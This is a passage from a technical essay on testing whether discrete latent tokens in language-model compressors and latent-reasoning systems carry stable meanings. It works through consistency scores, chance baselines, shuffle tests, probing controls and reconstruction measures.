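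A latent token has a reusable meaning, relative to properties chosen in advance, if $m(n)$ stays small as $n$ grows and the following conditions hold. The glosses must describe new occurrences that nobody used in writing them. They must also fit the token's occurrences much better than those of randomly picked tokens, which serve as the chance baseline, because a gloss such as "part of a sentence" would fit everything. Someone must be able to state beforehand a rule for how context selects the sense, just as words about rivers or money select the sense of "bank". Running the decompressor and reading the sense off its output does not count as such a rule, since every token would pass. The compressor and the decompressor must also agree on the sense in each context.

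The figure of 90 per cent is a choice, and tokens will meet the criterion to different degrees. The list of admissible properties is harder to choose. It has to include operations as well as contents. Otherwise the word "not" would fail, because it produces a different result with every neighbour even though its contribution is always the same. Once operations are allowed, however, someone defending code B can describe its first symbol as an instruction to shift the colour and the shape together by fixed amounts. People often negate statements but have no use for that shift, so the choice of operations, like the choice of properties, depends on what the reader of the dictionary can recognise and check.

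## Whether the same token turns up in similar contexts

If code 42 has a steady meaning, the passages in which the compressor emits it should have something in common. A researcher can check this by collecting the text around every occurrence and measuring how similar the passages are. This requires no access to the model's internals, and it can distinguish the two toy codes for coloured shapes. But it tests only how the compressor uses the code, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether the decompressor responds to it in the same way.

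We can measure the similarity of two messages as the share of attributes they have in common, so a red circle and a red square score 0.5. Two random messages agree on colour a third of the time and on shape a third of the time, so their average similarity is 0.33. In code A, two messages that both start with 0 are both red and agree on shape a third of the time, so their average is $(1+\tfrac13)/2=0.67$. In code B, two messages that both start with 0 are identical a third of the time and otherwise have nothing in common. Their average is 0.33, the same as chance. Someone who didn't know the chance value might mistake 0.33 for modest consistency.

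### The evidence for Z-tokens

Li and colleagues give three pairs of sentences with similar meanings and name Z-tokens that the sentences in each pair share. In one pair, the first sentence is "The government implemented sweeping economic reforms to address the financial crisis". The second describes much the same event in different words, with officials restructuring public finances to ease a debt emergency.

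| Subject of the pair | Shared Z-tokens | What Li and colleagues take them to capture | Content words in both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic reform | 42 and 87 | Government-led economic intervention | None |
| Climate change and farming | 156 and 203 | Environmental threat, urgency | Nearly all |
| Transport technology | 487 and 99 | Technological progress | None |

They also compressed the same sentence at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of each code is. The token sequences differed, but the decompressor turned them into text with the same meaning.

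Their one quantitative measure is the consistency score. Let a token $z$ occur $N$ times in a corpus, and let $\text{ctx}(o_p)$ be a window of fixed width in the text around its $p$-th occurrence. A frozen encoder $\mathcal{F}$, for which they give the language model BERT as an example, turns each window into a vector. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of occurrences:

$$C(z)=\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{p<q}\text{sim}\big(\mathcal{F}(\text{ctx}(o_p)),\,\mathcal{F}(\text{ctx}(o_q))\big).$$

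If a token occurs three times and the three pairs of occurrences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, $C(z)$ is 0.8. The mean over Z-tokens was 0.75 ± 0.11, where 0.11 is presumably the standard deviation across tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that identical tokens tend to appear in semantically coherent contexts.

The formula requires a position in the text for every occurrence, but a Z-token doesn't strictly have one because it is chosen using the whole input. The definition doesn't specify how to find the centre of the window, and a different rule could give different scores.

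Li and colleagues now make weaker claims from this evidence. In the first version of their paper, they listed interpretability among the design's advantages and compared Z-tokens to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. They called the tokens "polysemous encodings", meaning that each has several senses, and described the polysemy as "regular and concept-driven". In the later version, they deny that a Z-token has an "invariant standalone meaning", though they still use the word "interpretable" in their discussion of related work. Both versions include the sentence pairs and the score of 0.75. Neither the pairs nor the score could establish a fixed meaning, so the later wording fits this evidence better.

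### Why 0.75 needs a chance baseline

Li and colleagues do not report how similar two randomly chosen windows are. The usual measure of similarity between vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With many encoders, unrelated texts do not score near 0.

Suppose every text in a corpus has a 3 in the first place of its vector, and an encoder gives one text $(3,1)$ and another $(3,-1)$. Their cosine is $(9-1)/10=0.8$, but this high similarity comes from the 3, which doesn't distinguish any text from the others. Subtracting the average vector $(3,0)$ leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, whose cosine is −1. Researchers call this crowding of vectors into a narrow cone anisotropy.

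Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how similar unrelated vectors are in three language models, using vectors for words instead of whole passages. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. He also computed self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different contexts, which has the same form as the consistency score. He subtracted the average for random words in the same layer, because the raw score is hard to interpret without that baseline. In his example, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's vector hardly changes with context if random words average 0, but if they average 0.99, the word's own vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words.

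For sentence vectors, *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) puts the similarity of unrelated content at 0.4 to 0.7 in models of the BERT family, but gives this range as background, not as a new measurement. The Hugging Face page for *e5 large*, an embedding model, lists 0.7 to 1.0 as the expected range of its cosine scores and attributes this to a training setting. In the forum thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold reported a score of 0.847 for "beautiful" and "wound". A reply pointed out that search depends on the order of the scores and not on their absolute values, but the consistency score is an absolute value.

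Other encoders may have a much lower baseline. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares nineteen encoders and finds that many of those commonly used for search and similarity spread their variance evenly across directions. If random pairs score near 0 with the encoder Li and colleagues used, 0.75 would be an impressive result. The baseline therefore has to be measured with the same encoder and the same kind of window.

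The baseline is easy to measure. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), which compares representations of computer code, averages the cosine over 10,000 random pairs for each layer. It also reports the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. For many vectors of length 1, the square of this ratio is approximately the average cosine of a random pair, so a ratio of 0.84 corresponds to a baseline of about 0.7.

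With a purely hypothetical baseline of 0.70 for the Z-token experiment, the average token's score of 0.75 would exceed chance by 0.05, one sixth of the maximum possible 0.30. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.11, about a third of the tokens would score below 0.70, so their contexts would be less alike than random ones. With a baseline of 0.20, the average token would exceed chance by 0.55, more than two thirds of the possible 0.80, and almost no tokens would score below chance.

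Two further effects can raise the score even when the encoder is perfect. First, windows can overlap. At about five text tokens per Z-token, two occurrences of a code that are five places apart in the sequence are about 25 text tokens apart, so windows of 100 text tokens would share about 75. Second, Li and colleagues cut their training articles into blocks of 1,024 tokens, with 256 tokens of overlap between neighbours. If they cut the evaluation texts the same way, some pairs compare a passage with itself.

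The other effect comes from document topics. Any two passages from an article about a football club resemble each other more than random passages do, whatever codes they contain. A code that occurs ten times in one article and once in each of ten others has 20 occurrences, which form 190 pairs. The single article supplies 45 of those pairs, so nearly a quarter of the code's score would reflect how uniform that article is.

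Knowing how far a token's score exceeds chance also doesn't tell us how many senses the token has. Suppose random windows score 0.70 and windows that use a token in the same sense score 0.90. A frequent token with one sense then scores 0.90, a token with two equally common senses about 0.80, and a token with ten about 0.72. But a token with one vague sense could also score 0.80, the same as the token with two sharp senses, so the score cannot replace a count of the glosses a token needs.

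### How much the sentence pairs show

The sentence pairs are better evidence than the score. Each sentence has only seven to twelve words, and probably at most four Z-tokens. If the compressor drew four different codes for each sentence at random from 8,000 equally common ones, two sentences would share at least one code about $4\times4/8{,}000=0.2$ per cent of the time, and exactly two codes about once in 900,000 pairs. Even a long search through random pairs would be unlikely to find three such pairs.

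In practice, chance matches are more likely than these odds. Some codes may be much more common than others, despite the penalty on uneven use. If half of all choices fell evenly on 100 popular codes, the chance of at least one match would rise from 0.2 per cent to about 4 per cent. Each choice also depends on the codes before it, so a first match can make a second more likely.

The shared codes also have more than one possible meaning. The climate sentences repeat "agricultural productivity" and "climate change" almost word for word, so their shared codes could stand for words instead of concepts. The economic pair rules this out, because its two sentences share no content words. But codes 42 and 87 could still mark a topic such as public finance rather than government intervention. A useful control would be a sentence like "The government abandoned its economic reforms after the financial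 crisis". If the compressor used codes 42 and 87 there too, they would not be specific to government intervention.

The main weakness is that Li and colleagues give selected examples without reporting how often paraphrases share a code. The rate could be nine in ten or one in twenty. A few hundred paraphrase pairs from an existing collection would be enough to estimate it, with unrelated pairs and pairs on the same topic for comparison.

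The resampling result is ambiguous by itself, because different sequences with the same meaning could be synonyms, but an opaque code can also have many sequences that decode to the same text. But the overlap between two samples of the same sentence gives a practical ceiling for the overlap between paraphrases. If two samples of one sentence share 40 per cent of their codes, paraphrases that share 30 per cent are close to the most one could expect. If the two samples share 95 per cent, a 30 per cent overlap between paraphrases means that wording affects the codes a great deal.

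### A shuffle test

A better consistency score would compare each token's score with the score expected by chance in the documents where it occurs. The researcher first compresses a corpus, always taking the highest-scoring code to avoid sampling noise, and assigns each code a place in the text by a rule fixed in advance. The researcher then removes duplicate passages and computes $C(z)$ using only pairs of occurrences from different documents, which excludes pairs from overlapping windows and stops one repetitive article from dominating the score.

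The researcher then shuffles the codes within each document, randomly exchanging them between positions, but only with codes from the same frequency band, such as the most common tenth of the codebook. Suppose a football report has code 42 beside a sentence about the transfer deadline and code 610, which is about equally common, beside the final score. After the shuffle, code 42 may be beside the final score. Each code still occurs the same number of times in each document, so any similarity due to the documents' topics remains. Rare codes may cluster in unusual passages, such as lists of names, so the frequency bands ensure that a rare code moves only to places where rare codes occur.

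Let $C_b(z)$ be the token's score after the $b$-th of $B$ shuffles. The excess consistency and the p-value are

$$\Delta(z)=C(z)-\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}C_b(z),\qquad p(z)=\frac{1+\#\{b: C_b(z)\ge C(z)\}}{B+1}.$$

Suppose a code scores 0.78 and its shuffled scores average 0.74, giving an excess of 0.04. If 12 of 999 shuffles reach 0.78 or more, the p-value is $13/1{,}000=0.013$, so chance alone would produce a score this high about once in 77 tries.

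A code that means "football" and can occur anywhere in a football report would have no excess in this test, because the shuffle moves it from one football passage to another. But a topic can be a legitimate meaning, and a second shuffle that moves codes between documents can detect it. If the second shuffle gives a baseline of 0.70, the hypothetical code is 0.08 above chance, of which 0.04 comes from the topics of its documents and 0.04 from the particular passages in which it occurs.

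With 8,000 tokens, about 400 would pass a 5 per cent threshold even if none had any meaning. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/8,000, or about six in a million. A p-value that small requires about 160,000 shuffles. The Benjamini-Hochberg method needs fewer shuffles and limits the share of false results among the tokens that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05\,k/8{,}000$, and accepts the first $k$ tokens. If 1,200 tokens have p-values of 0.0075 or less, they all pass. Chance alone would produce at most about 60 p-values that small, which is 5 per cent of the 1,200. Tokens in a document compete for the same positions, so their p-values aren't independent. As a check, the researcher can run the whole procedure on an already shuffled corpus and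 confirm that almost nothing passes.

The mean excess is not enough either, because it would be 0.05 both if all 8,000 tokens had an excess of 0.05 and if 1,000 tokens had 0.40 and the rest had none. In the first case no dictionary entry would be much use, whereas in the second an eighth of the codebook might deserve entries. Even then, if those 1,000 tokens made up only 2 per cent of all occurrences, a reader with the dictionary could interpret very little of a compressed text.

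Low consistency would not prove that a token is meaningless. Ethayarajh found that words such as "the", "of" and "to" had among the lowest self-similarity, although they do not have many senses. He concluded that a word's vectors vary more because of the variety of its contexts than because of the number of its senses. A latent token for negation would similarly turn up in texts on any subject. Running the shuffle test on English content words like "deadline" and function words like "not" would show what scores real words get.

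### One meaning in one corpus, another elsewhere

A token could pass every step of this test and still lack a stable meaning, because a corpus is only a small part of the language. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) while looking for the meanings of individual neurons, which are single numbers in the model's vectors. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four corpora and read the ten sentences in each corpus that activated a neuron most strongly.

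The top sentences for neuron 221 differed from corpus to corpus. In Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In a question-answering set based on Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters handling objects, such as pulling a document out of a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have formed a clear but wrong account of the neuron.

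To find out how common this was, two annotators examined 87 sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and only 14 per cent of the random sets, but they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. So an individual neuron was no more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora.

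Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region in each corpus. Neighbouring sentences within a region are similar, so almost any selection of them shows a pattern. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

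Some meanings did hold in all four corpora. The researchers sorted the sentences of each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In a single corpus, between 23 and 30 per cent of the combinations of neuron and word showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed one in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce, but most trends found in one corpus did not carry over to the others.

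Latent tokens avoid part of this problem. A neuron has a value for every sentence, so researchers look at the sentences where that value is most extreme. A latent token either occurs or doesn't, so they can examine a random sample of all its occurrences. The differences between corpora remain, however. Tokens assigned by nearest neighbour are especially prone to the problem, because texts in one region of the encoder's space tend to look alike even if the region's boundaries are arbitrary.

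Testing on varied data makes the illusion less likely but does not rule it out. In response to Bolukbasi and colleagues, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tests neurons on prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly only in one kind of text. For Z-tokens, HotpotQA would be a poor second corpus because its passages come from Wikipedia, on which Li and colleagues trained the compressor. The novels and film scripts in NarrativeQA, which they use to evaluate question answering, would be a harder test.

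Repeating the shuffle test separately on each corpus would miss a case like neuron 221, whose sentences were coherent within every corpus. The comparison has to cross from one to the other. If a token has $n_A$ occurrences in corpus $A$ and $n_B$ in corpus $B$, the score to compute is

$$C_{AB}(z)=\frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{p\in A}\sum_{q\in B}\text{sim}\big(\mathcal{F}(\text{ctx}(o_p)),\,\mathcal{F}(\text{ctx}(o_q))\big),$$

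again minus its average after shuffling within documents. A token with an excess of 0.06 in Wikipedia, 0.05 in novels and zero across the two would have two local patterns of use and no common meaning that the encoder can detect.

### Power-law frequencies

For Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the evidence of reuse is about how often each token occurs, not where. Ramji and colleagues started with 64 reserved tokens in equal proportions. After the full training, one token was much more common than the rest, and the frequencies fell off in a curve that they compare to Zipf's law. In its simplest form, the law says that the $r$-th most common word in a text occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/r$. With 64 tokens, the most common would make up 21 per cent of all occurrences, the second 10.5 per cent and the last 0.3 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent each if all were used equally. Ramji and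 colleagues take the curve to indicate "that meaningful concepts and re-use patterns are learned".

The token distribution does show that training changed how the model uses the tokens. A model that skipped the warm-up cycles and went straight to reinforcement learning produced a curve less like a power law, and it solved 82.0 per cent of the competition problems, nearly nine percentage points fewer than the fully trained model. In this one comparison, the more language-like distribution went with better performance. But there are only 64 distinct tokens and sequences can run to 128, so any sequence longer than 64 has to repeat a token.

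Such curves don't show that tokens have meanings, because meaningless words can produce them too. In 1957, the psychologist George Miller pointed out that typing at random also produces a power law. Suppose a keyboard has 26 letters and a space bar, all equally likely at every stroke, and a word is whatever falls between two spaces. Each added letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer but multiplies the number of possible words by 26. Frequency therefore falls with rank roughly as $r^{-\log 27/\log 26}=r^{-1.01}$, which is almost exactly Zipf's law.

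Miller's mechanism doesn't apply directly to the reserved tokens, because each is a single unit and not a string of letters. A closer parallel is a process in which being chosen once makes an option more likely to be chosen again. For example, an urn starts with one ball of each of 64 colours, and each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same colour. In the long run, the most common colour makes up 7.4 per cent of the balls on average and the rarest 0.02 per cent. The distribution isn't a true power law, but it is steeply uneven purely because of chance in the early draws. Ramji and colleagues' model trains repeatedly on its own generated sequences, which could favour tokens that happened to be common early on.

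Testing whether a reserved token has a meaning would require relating its use to the content of the problems. A researcher could compare how often the token occurs in problems about geometry and in problems about probability, then shuffle the problem labels to see how large a difference chance would produce. The comparison should use frequency because common tokens would appear in almost every sequence. If each position were an independent draw, a token with a 21 per cent share would be missing from fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 30 tokens.

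## What probes can show about a token

A consistency score measures whether the passages around a code resemble one another, but not what they have in common. To test for a specific property, such as a passage's topic or the presence of a negation, a researcher labels a collection of texts with that property and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the token. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the token meets the first of Harding's conditions for representation. The result depends heavily on what "the token" refers to, because a researcher can train a probe on any of three things.

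### Identity, codebook vector and hidden state

A probe can take as input the token's identity (for example, the number 42), its codebook vector, or the hidden state at its position. Only the hidden state differs from one occurrence of code 42 to the next.

A code's codebook vector holds no more information about a text than the code's identity does, since looking up 42 always returns the same vector. But the vector also shows which other codes are nearby, and a probe can use that. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 6,000 of 8,000 codes and tests it on the other 2,000. If codes with similar vectors have similar uses, the probe can predict properties of the test codes from their vectors, which would be impossible from their identities alone. One could then draft dictionary entries for rare codes from those of their neighbours. The test codes must be absent from training, because a linear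 probe for a yes-or-no property can usually reproduce any labelling of 1,001 vectors with 1,000 numbers each. A perfect score on the 64 reserved tokens of Abstract Chain-of-Thought would therefore be no evidence that their vectors reflect the property if the probe had been trained on those same tokens.

Probes on hidden states tend to get the best scores, but those scores are the easiest to misread. When a compressor processes a report on a football match, it can attend to the whole report from the position of code 42. A probe on the hidden state there may well predict "sport", but it might do equally well if another code were in that position. In that case, the token is only a slot where the model stores information from the text.

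Abstract Chain-of-Thought relies on such slots by design. Ramji and colleagues describe the path from the reasoning $C$ to the answer $Y$ as $C\to H\to Y$, where $H$ stands for the hidden states at the reserved tokens' positions. With $X$ for the question and $Z$ for the token identities, they derive

$$I(C;Y\mid X,Z)\le I(C;H\mid X,Z).$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning and the answer share, given the question and the identities. The answer can't contain more of this information than the hidden states do. Since the identities are taken as known, the inequality covers only what the hidden states add to them. In the first training cycle, when the tokens are random, only their number depends on the reasoning. A step of 40 words or word pieces receives between 1 and 20 reserved tokens. A printout of the tokens would therefore show roughly how long the reasoning was, but not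 what it was about.

Later the token identities can carry more information, but still not much. A full sequence of 128 tokens from a list of 64 holds at most $128\times 6=768$ bits. By comparison, a single hidden state of the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 65,536 bits (4,096 numbers at 16 bits each).

*UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a compressor with soft tokens, gives all its inserted gist tokens the same embedding, so their identities carry no information. Yet at fourfold compression, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 60.4 points on a set of long-context tasks, compared with 63.9 for the same model with the full text. The compressed version had only the activations at the gist positions, a short stretch of recent words and some fixed starting tokens. One baseline in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues,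 2025) inserted no tokens and simply averaged the activations of neighbouring words. It made roughly half as many errors as ordinary gist tokens on three question-answering sets.

### Feeding the codes into a fresh pass

To find out whether the information is in the codes or only in the slots, a researcher can run the compressor and keep only the code numbers, discarding even the vectors that the model stored for attention. The researcher then feeds the numbers into a new forward pass without the source text and trains a new probe on the hidden states from that pass. Any information about the source that this probe recovers must have come from the code numbers.

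Suppose the texts fall into ten equally common topics, and a probe on the original hidden states identifies the right one 92 per cent of the time. If the fresh pass gives 90 per cent, the codes carry almost everything the probe could find. If it gives 40 per cent, most of the information was in the slots. Codes from a different text should lower the score to about 10 per cent. If they don't, something other than the codes is revealing the topic, such as the sequence length.

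Li and colleagues' decompressor always meets these conditions, because it receives the Z-tokens and its own previous words but never the source text. The auxiliary decoder in Discrete Latent Reasoning meets them too, since it receives only the embeddings of the codes. Token Assorted's decoder also receives the prompt, which a tester would have to withhold.

A successful fresh pass is evidence about the whole sequence, not about any single token. With code B from the toy example, a fresh pass on both symbols would recover the colour every time, but a fresh pass on only one would do no better than chance. Testing code 42 itself requires feeding it in alone or among neighbours taken from other texts.

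### A table is the best probe for an identity

Any rule that predicts a label from a single code number is a table with one prediction per code, so no neural network is necessary. With enough data, the best table gives each code its most frequent label. If code 42 occurs 100 times, 70 in legal texts, 20 in business news and 10 in sports reports, the table predicts "legal" for that code and is right 70 per cent of the time.

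Accuracy misses any information that doesn't change the prediction. Suppose there are two equally common codes, and one occurs in legal texts 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. The table predicts "legal" for both and is right 75 per cent of the time, but so is someone who ignores the codes and always answers "legal". Mutual information registers the difference between the two codes. For codes $z$ and labels $y$ it is

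$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_{z,y}p(z,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)} .$$

Suppose two codes are equally common. The first occurs in sports reports 80 per cent of the time and in business news 20 per cent of the time, and the second does the reverse. The four joint probabilities of code and label are then 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits, out of the one bit needed to know the label for certain.

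Estimates of this quantity from a sample are too high on average, because chance makes some codes look partial to some labels. When codes and labels are unrelated, the first-order size of the error with $K$ codes, $L$ labels and $N$ occurrences is

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{(K-1)(L-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

For 8,000 codes, 10 labels and 100,000 occurrences, this is $7{,}999\times9/138{,}629\approx0.52$ bits. Ten equally common labels have an uncertainty of 3.32 bits, so a codebook of meaningless tokens would seem to remove about 16 per cent of it. The true error is larger, about 0.6 bits if all codes and labels are equally common, because the formula assumes many occurrences of each pair of code and label, and here the average is 1.25. Accuracy is inflated in the same way. With random labels, a table scored on the occurrences used to build it would be right about 25 per cent of the time,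 compared with 10 per cent by chance.

Scoring the table on new texts removes the error in accuracy. For mutual information, a researcher can shuffle the labels many times, recompute the estimate each time, and subtract the average from the original estimate. If the label is the topic of a window, all the tokens in that window share it, so the researcher must shuffle labels between whole windows. One window of 1,024 text tokens yields about 200 Z-tokens, so 100,000 occurrences come from about 500 windows and have only about 500 independent labels.

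### When the probe itself does the learning

A table is impractical for combinations of codes, because 8,000 codes form 64 million ordered pairs, more than any realistic sample could cover. Measuring what a code contributes together with its neighbours therefore requires a trained classifier that can generalise, but such a classifier may score well because of what it has learned itself rather than what the codes contain.

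Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. To build a control task, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes, researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random label and relabel the whole corpus accordingly. If "walk" is assigned "noun", it is labelled a noun everywhere it appears. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores well on both is good at memorising words, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the representation. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer networks of similar accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to limit the complexity of such networks, often did not improve their selectivity.

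The control has a weakness that matters for latent tokens. Its labels are random, but each word keeps the same label throughout, so a representation that preserves the word's identity contains what the control task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that a control task is unlike real language because "love" is always a noun or always a verb in it, and that the best model for the task is a pure memoriser.

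A probe on code identities should memorise, because a dictionary is a lookup table. If a control task gave every code a random label, a table would reproduce those labels almost perfectly. Its selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control, could then be $70-100=-30$ points even though no better probe exists. Control tasks are therefore suited to probes on hidden states or code sequences. For identities, the right control shuffles labels among occurrences, so that the same code receives different labels in different places.

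*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This could be read as giving each occurrence of an input its own random label. Even the most powerful probe would then perform at chance on new data, so the control would not measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

More recent work designs the control around the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of thought will recover a correct result. States from early positions succeed more often than states from late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same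 position. The probes' AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one) exceeded that of the within-position shuffle by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they detected more than position. Probes of latent tokens need the same precaution, because if code 42 tends to come first in a sequence and articles tend to open with a definition, the code will predict definitions regardless of what it means.

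### Counting the cost of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Imagine that sender and receiver both have the codes but only the sender has the labels. They start with the same untrained probe and update it after each label, or in practice after each block of labels. The cost of a label is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave it beforehand:

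$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid z_i,\ \text{earlier examples}).$$

If a property is easy to extract from the tokens, its labels soon take few bits to transmit, but each exception the probe has to memorise adds more bits.

A table can serve as the probe here as well. Suppose there are two labels, sport and business, and the table gives a label the probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ if it has accompanied the code $k$ times in $n$ occurrences so far. If code 42 occurs eight times and always in sports reports, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. Their product is 1/9, so the eight labels take $\log_2 9=3.2$ bits instead of the 8 bits needed without the code. If four of the eight are business news, the labels take 9.3 bits, which is more than without the code. A code that occurs once saves no bits. Chance patterns therefore increase the number of bits on average instead of adding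 spurious information.

Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's data with a probe known for its low selectivity, and they report that the method doesn't require tuning the probe's settings. For a codebook, the method can also compare a table of code identities with a probe on the codebook vectors. If the vector probe transmits the labels in fewer bits, then codes with similar vectors have similar uses.

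### Speech units have an inventory to check against

Speech researchers face a similar but easier problem. Some speech models turn a recording into discrete units, typically one for every 20 milliseconds, chosen from a list of a few hundred. No one assigned these units meanings either. But linguists have an inventory of phones, the individual sounds of speech, and software can label every frame of a recording with a phone by aligning the recording with its transcript.

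Phone purity is the share of frames that one would label correctly by giving each unit its most frequent phone. If $n(z,y)$ is the number of frames with unit $z$ and phone $y$, then

$$\text{purity}=\frac1N\sum_z\max_y n(z,y).$$

Suppose unit 17 covers 100 frames, of which 80 are an *s*, and unit 30 covers 50 frames, of which 30 are an *a*. The purity is $(80+30)/150=73$ per cent, which is also the accuracy of the label table on those frames. Purity rises with the number of units and reaches 100 per cent if every frame has its own unit. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) therefore also reports the reverse measure, which is the share of each phone's frames that fall into its most frequent unit. It also reports the mutual information between phones and units as a fraction of the uncertainty about the phone. Units made by clustering the model's own features matched phones better than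 units made by clustering simple acoustic measurements.

Speech also has far more data per unit. A hundred hours contain 18 million frames, so the bias formula gives less than a thousandth of a bit for 500 units and 40 phones. The effective sample is smaller because neighbouring frames often belong to the same sound, but the bias is still negligible.

Text compressors have no such inventory. Linguists have lists of parts of speech, types of names and senses of words, but these describe words, whereas a Z-token stands for about five text tokens and has no definite place in the text. If a code matches none of the available labels, it may be meaningless, or the list may lack the right label.

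### Probing studies of compressed text

Arithmetic comes closest to an agreed inventory, because people can agree on the steps of a calculation. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (*CALR*, 2026) used such steps to examine three systems that compress rendered reasoning. They gave a frozen text decoder each system's latent tokens but not the question, then counted how many steps of the reference solution appeared in the decoded text. "Adding 4 to 24 gives 28" counts as the step $4+24=28$, while a bare mention of 28 does not. For a chance baseline, they also compared the decoded text with the solution to another problem.

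| System | Kind of token | Steps found, same problem | Steps found, other problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete Latent Reasoning, without reinforcement learning | Discrete | 53% | 13% |
| Render-of-Thought | Soft | 1% | 1% |
| CALR | Soft | 74% | 7% |

This result is a new pass for Discrete Latent Reasoning, which Wei and colleagues reproduced themselves, and it includes a baseline. The codes score 40 points above chance, so they carry steps specific to the problem. They preserve little of the wording, as the decoded text had a character similarity of only 0.09 to the reference. The decoded examples that Chang and colleagues print are consistent with this. In one, the name Eliza becomes Ethan, but the equations $40\times10=400$ and $5\times12=60$ are unchanged.

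The figures for the soft tokens need more caution. CALR has an advantage in the comparison because its training rewards tokens that this same decoder can turn into the right derivation. The 1 per cent for Render-of-Thought shows only that this decoder could not find the steps, and a different decoder might find them.

These percentages don't show what any single code means. A first step would be to count how often each code occurs in problems that require division. The standard test set is too small for this. Its 1,319 problems have about 6.5 codes each, which gives about 8,600 occurrences for a codebook of 10,000 codes. An estimate of the mutual information between the codes and the division label would have a bias of about 0.84 bits, when the true value can be at most one bit. The training set of 385,000 problems is large enough, since it would supply 2.5 million occurrences and reduce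 the bias to about 0.003 bits.

In *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that different soft gist tokens in the in-context autoencoder attended to much the same parts of the text, so one can't assume that each token holds its own passage. They also trained a separate small compressor on the hidden states of each layer and measured how well a model could answer questions from the compressed output. The final layer gave the worst results, so a probe that fails on that layer may miss information that was available in earlier ones.

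Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Deng and colleagues found that in earlier gist-token models, most words attended little to the compressed text of previous chunks, whatever it contained. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns of "false interpretability" in models that reason in latent states, because a direction can be readable without affecting behaviour. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares continuous vectors with written reasoning, then changes the vectors and observes the output. Results from Discrete Latent Reasoning show why this second step is necessary. Wei and colleagues recovered half of the arithmetic from its codes, but replacing those codes hardly changed its answers.

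## What accurate reconstruction does and does not prove

Turning the latent tokens back into text and comparing the result with the original is a more direct check than probing. Li and colleagues report almost perfect scores for Z-tokens, and Chang and colleagues print derivations that their decoder recovered from a few codes. Accurate reconstruction shows that information about the text reached the decoder. By the re-encoding argument, it can't show that single tokens have meanings. It also doesn't show how much of the text came from the codes, because a decoder built on a language model can fill gaps with the most likely continuation.

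### BLEU and cross-entropy

BLEU is a measure from machine translation that counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the original. BLEU-4 uses sequences of one to four tokens. If $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-token sequences that match, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the original, then

$$\text{BLEU-4}=\min\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot\big(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\big)^{1/4},$$

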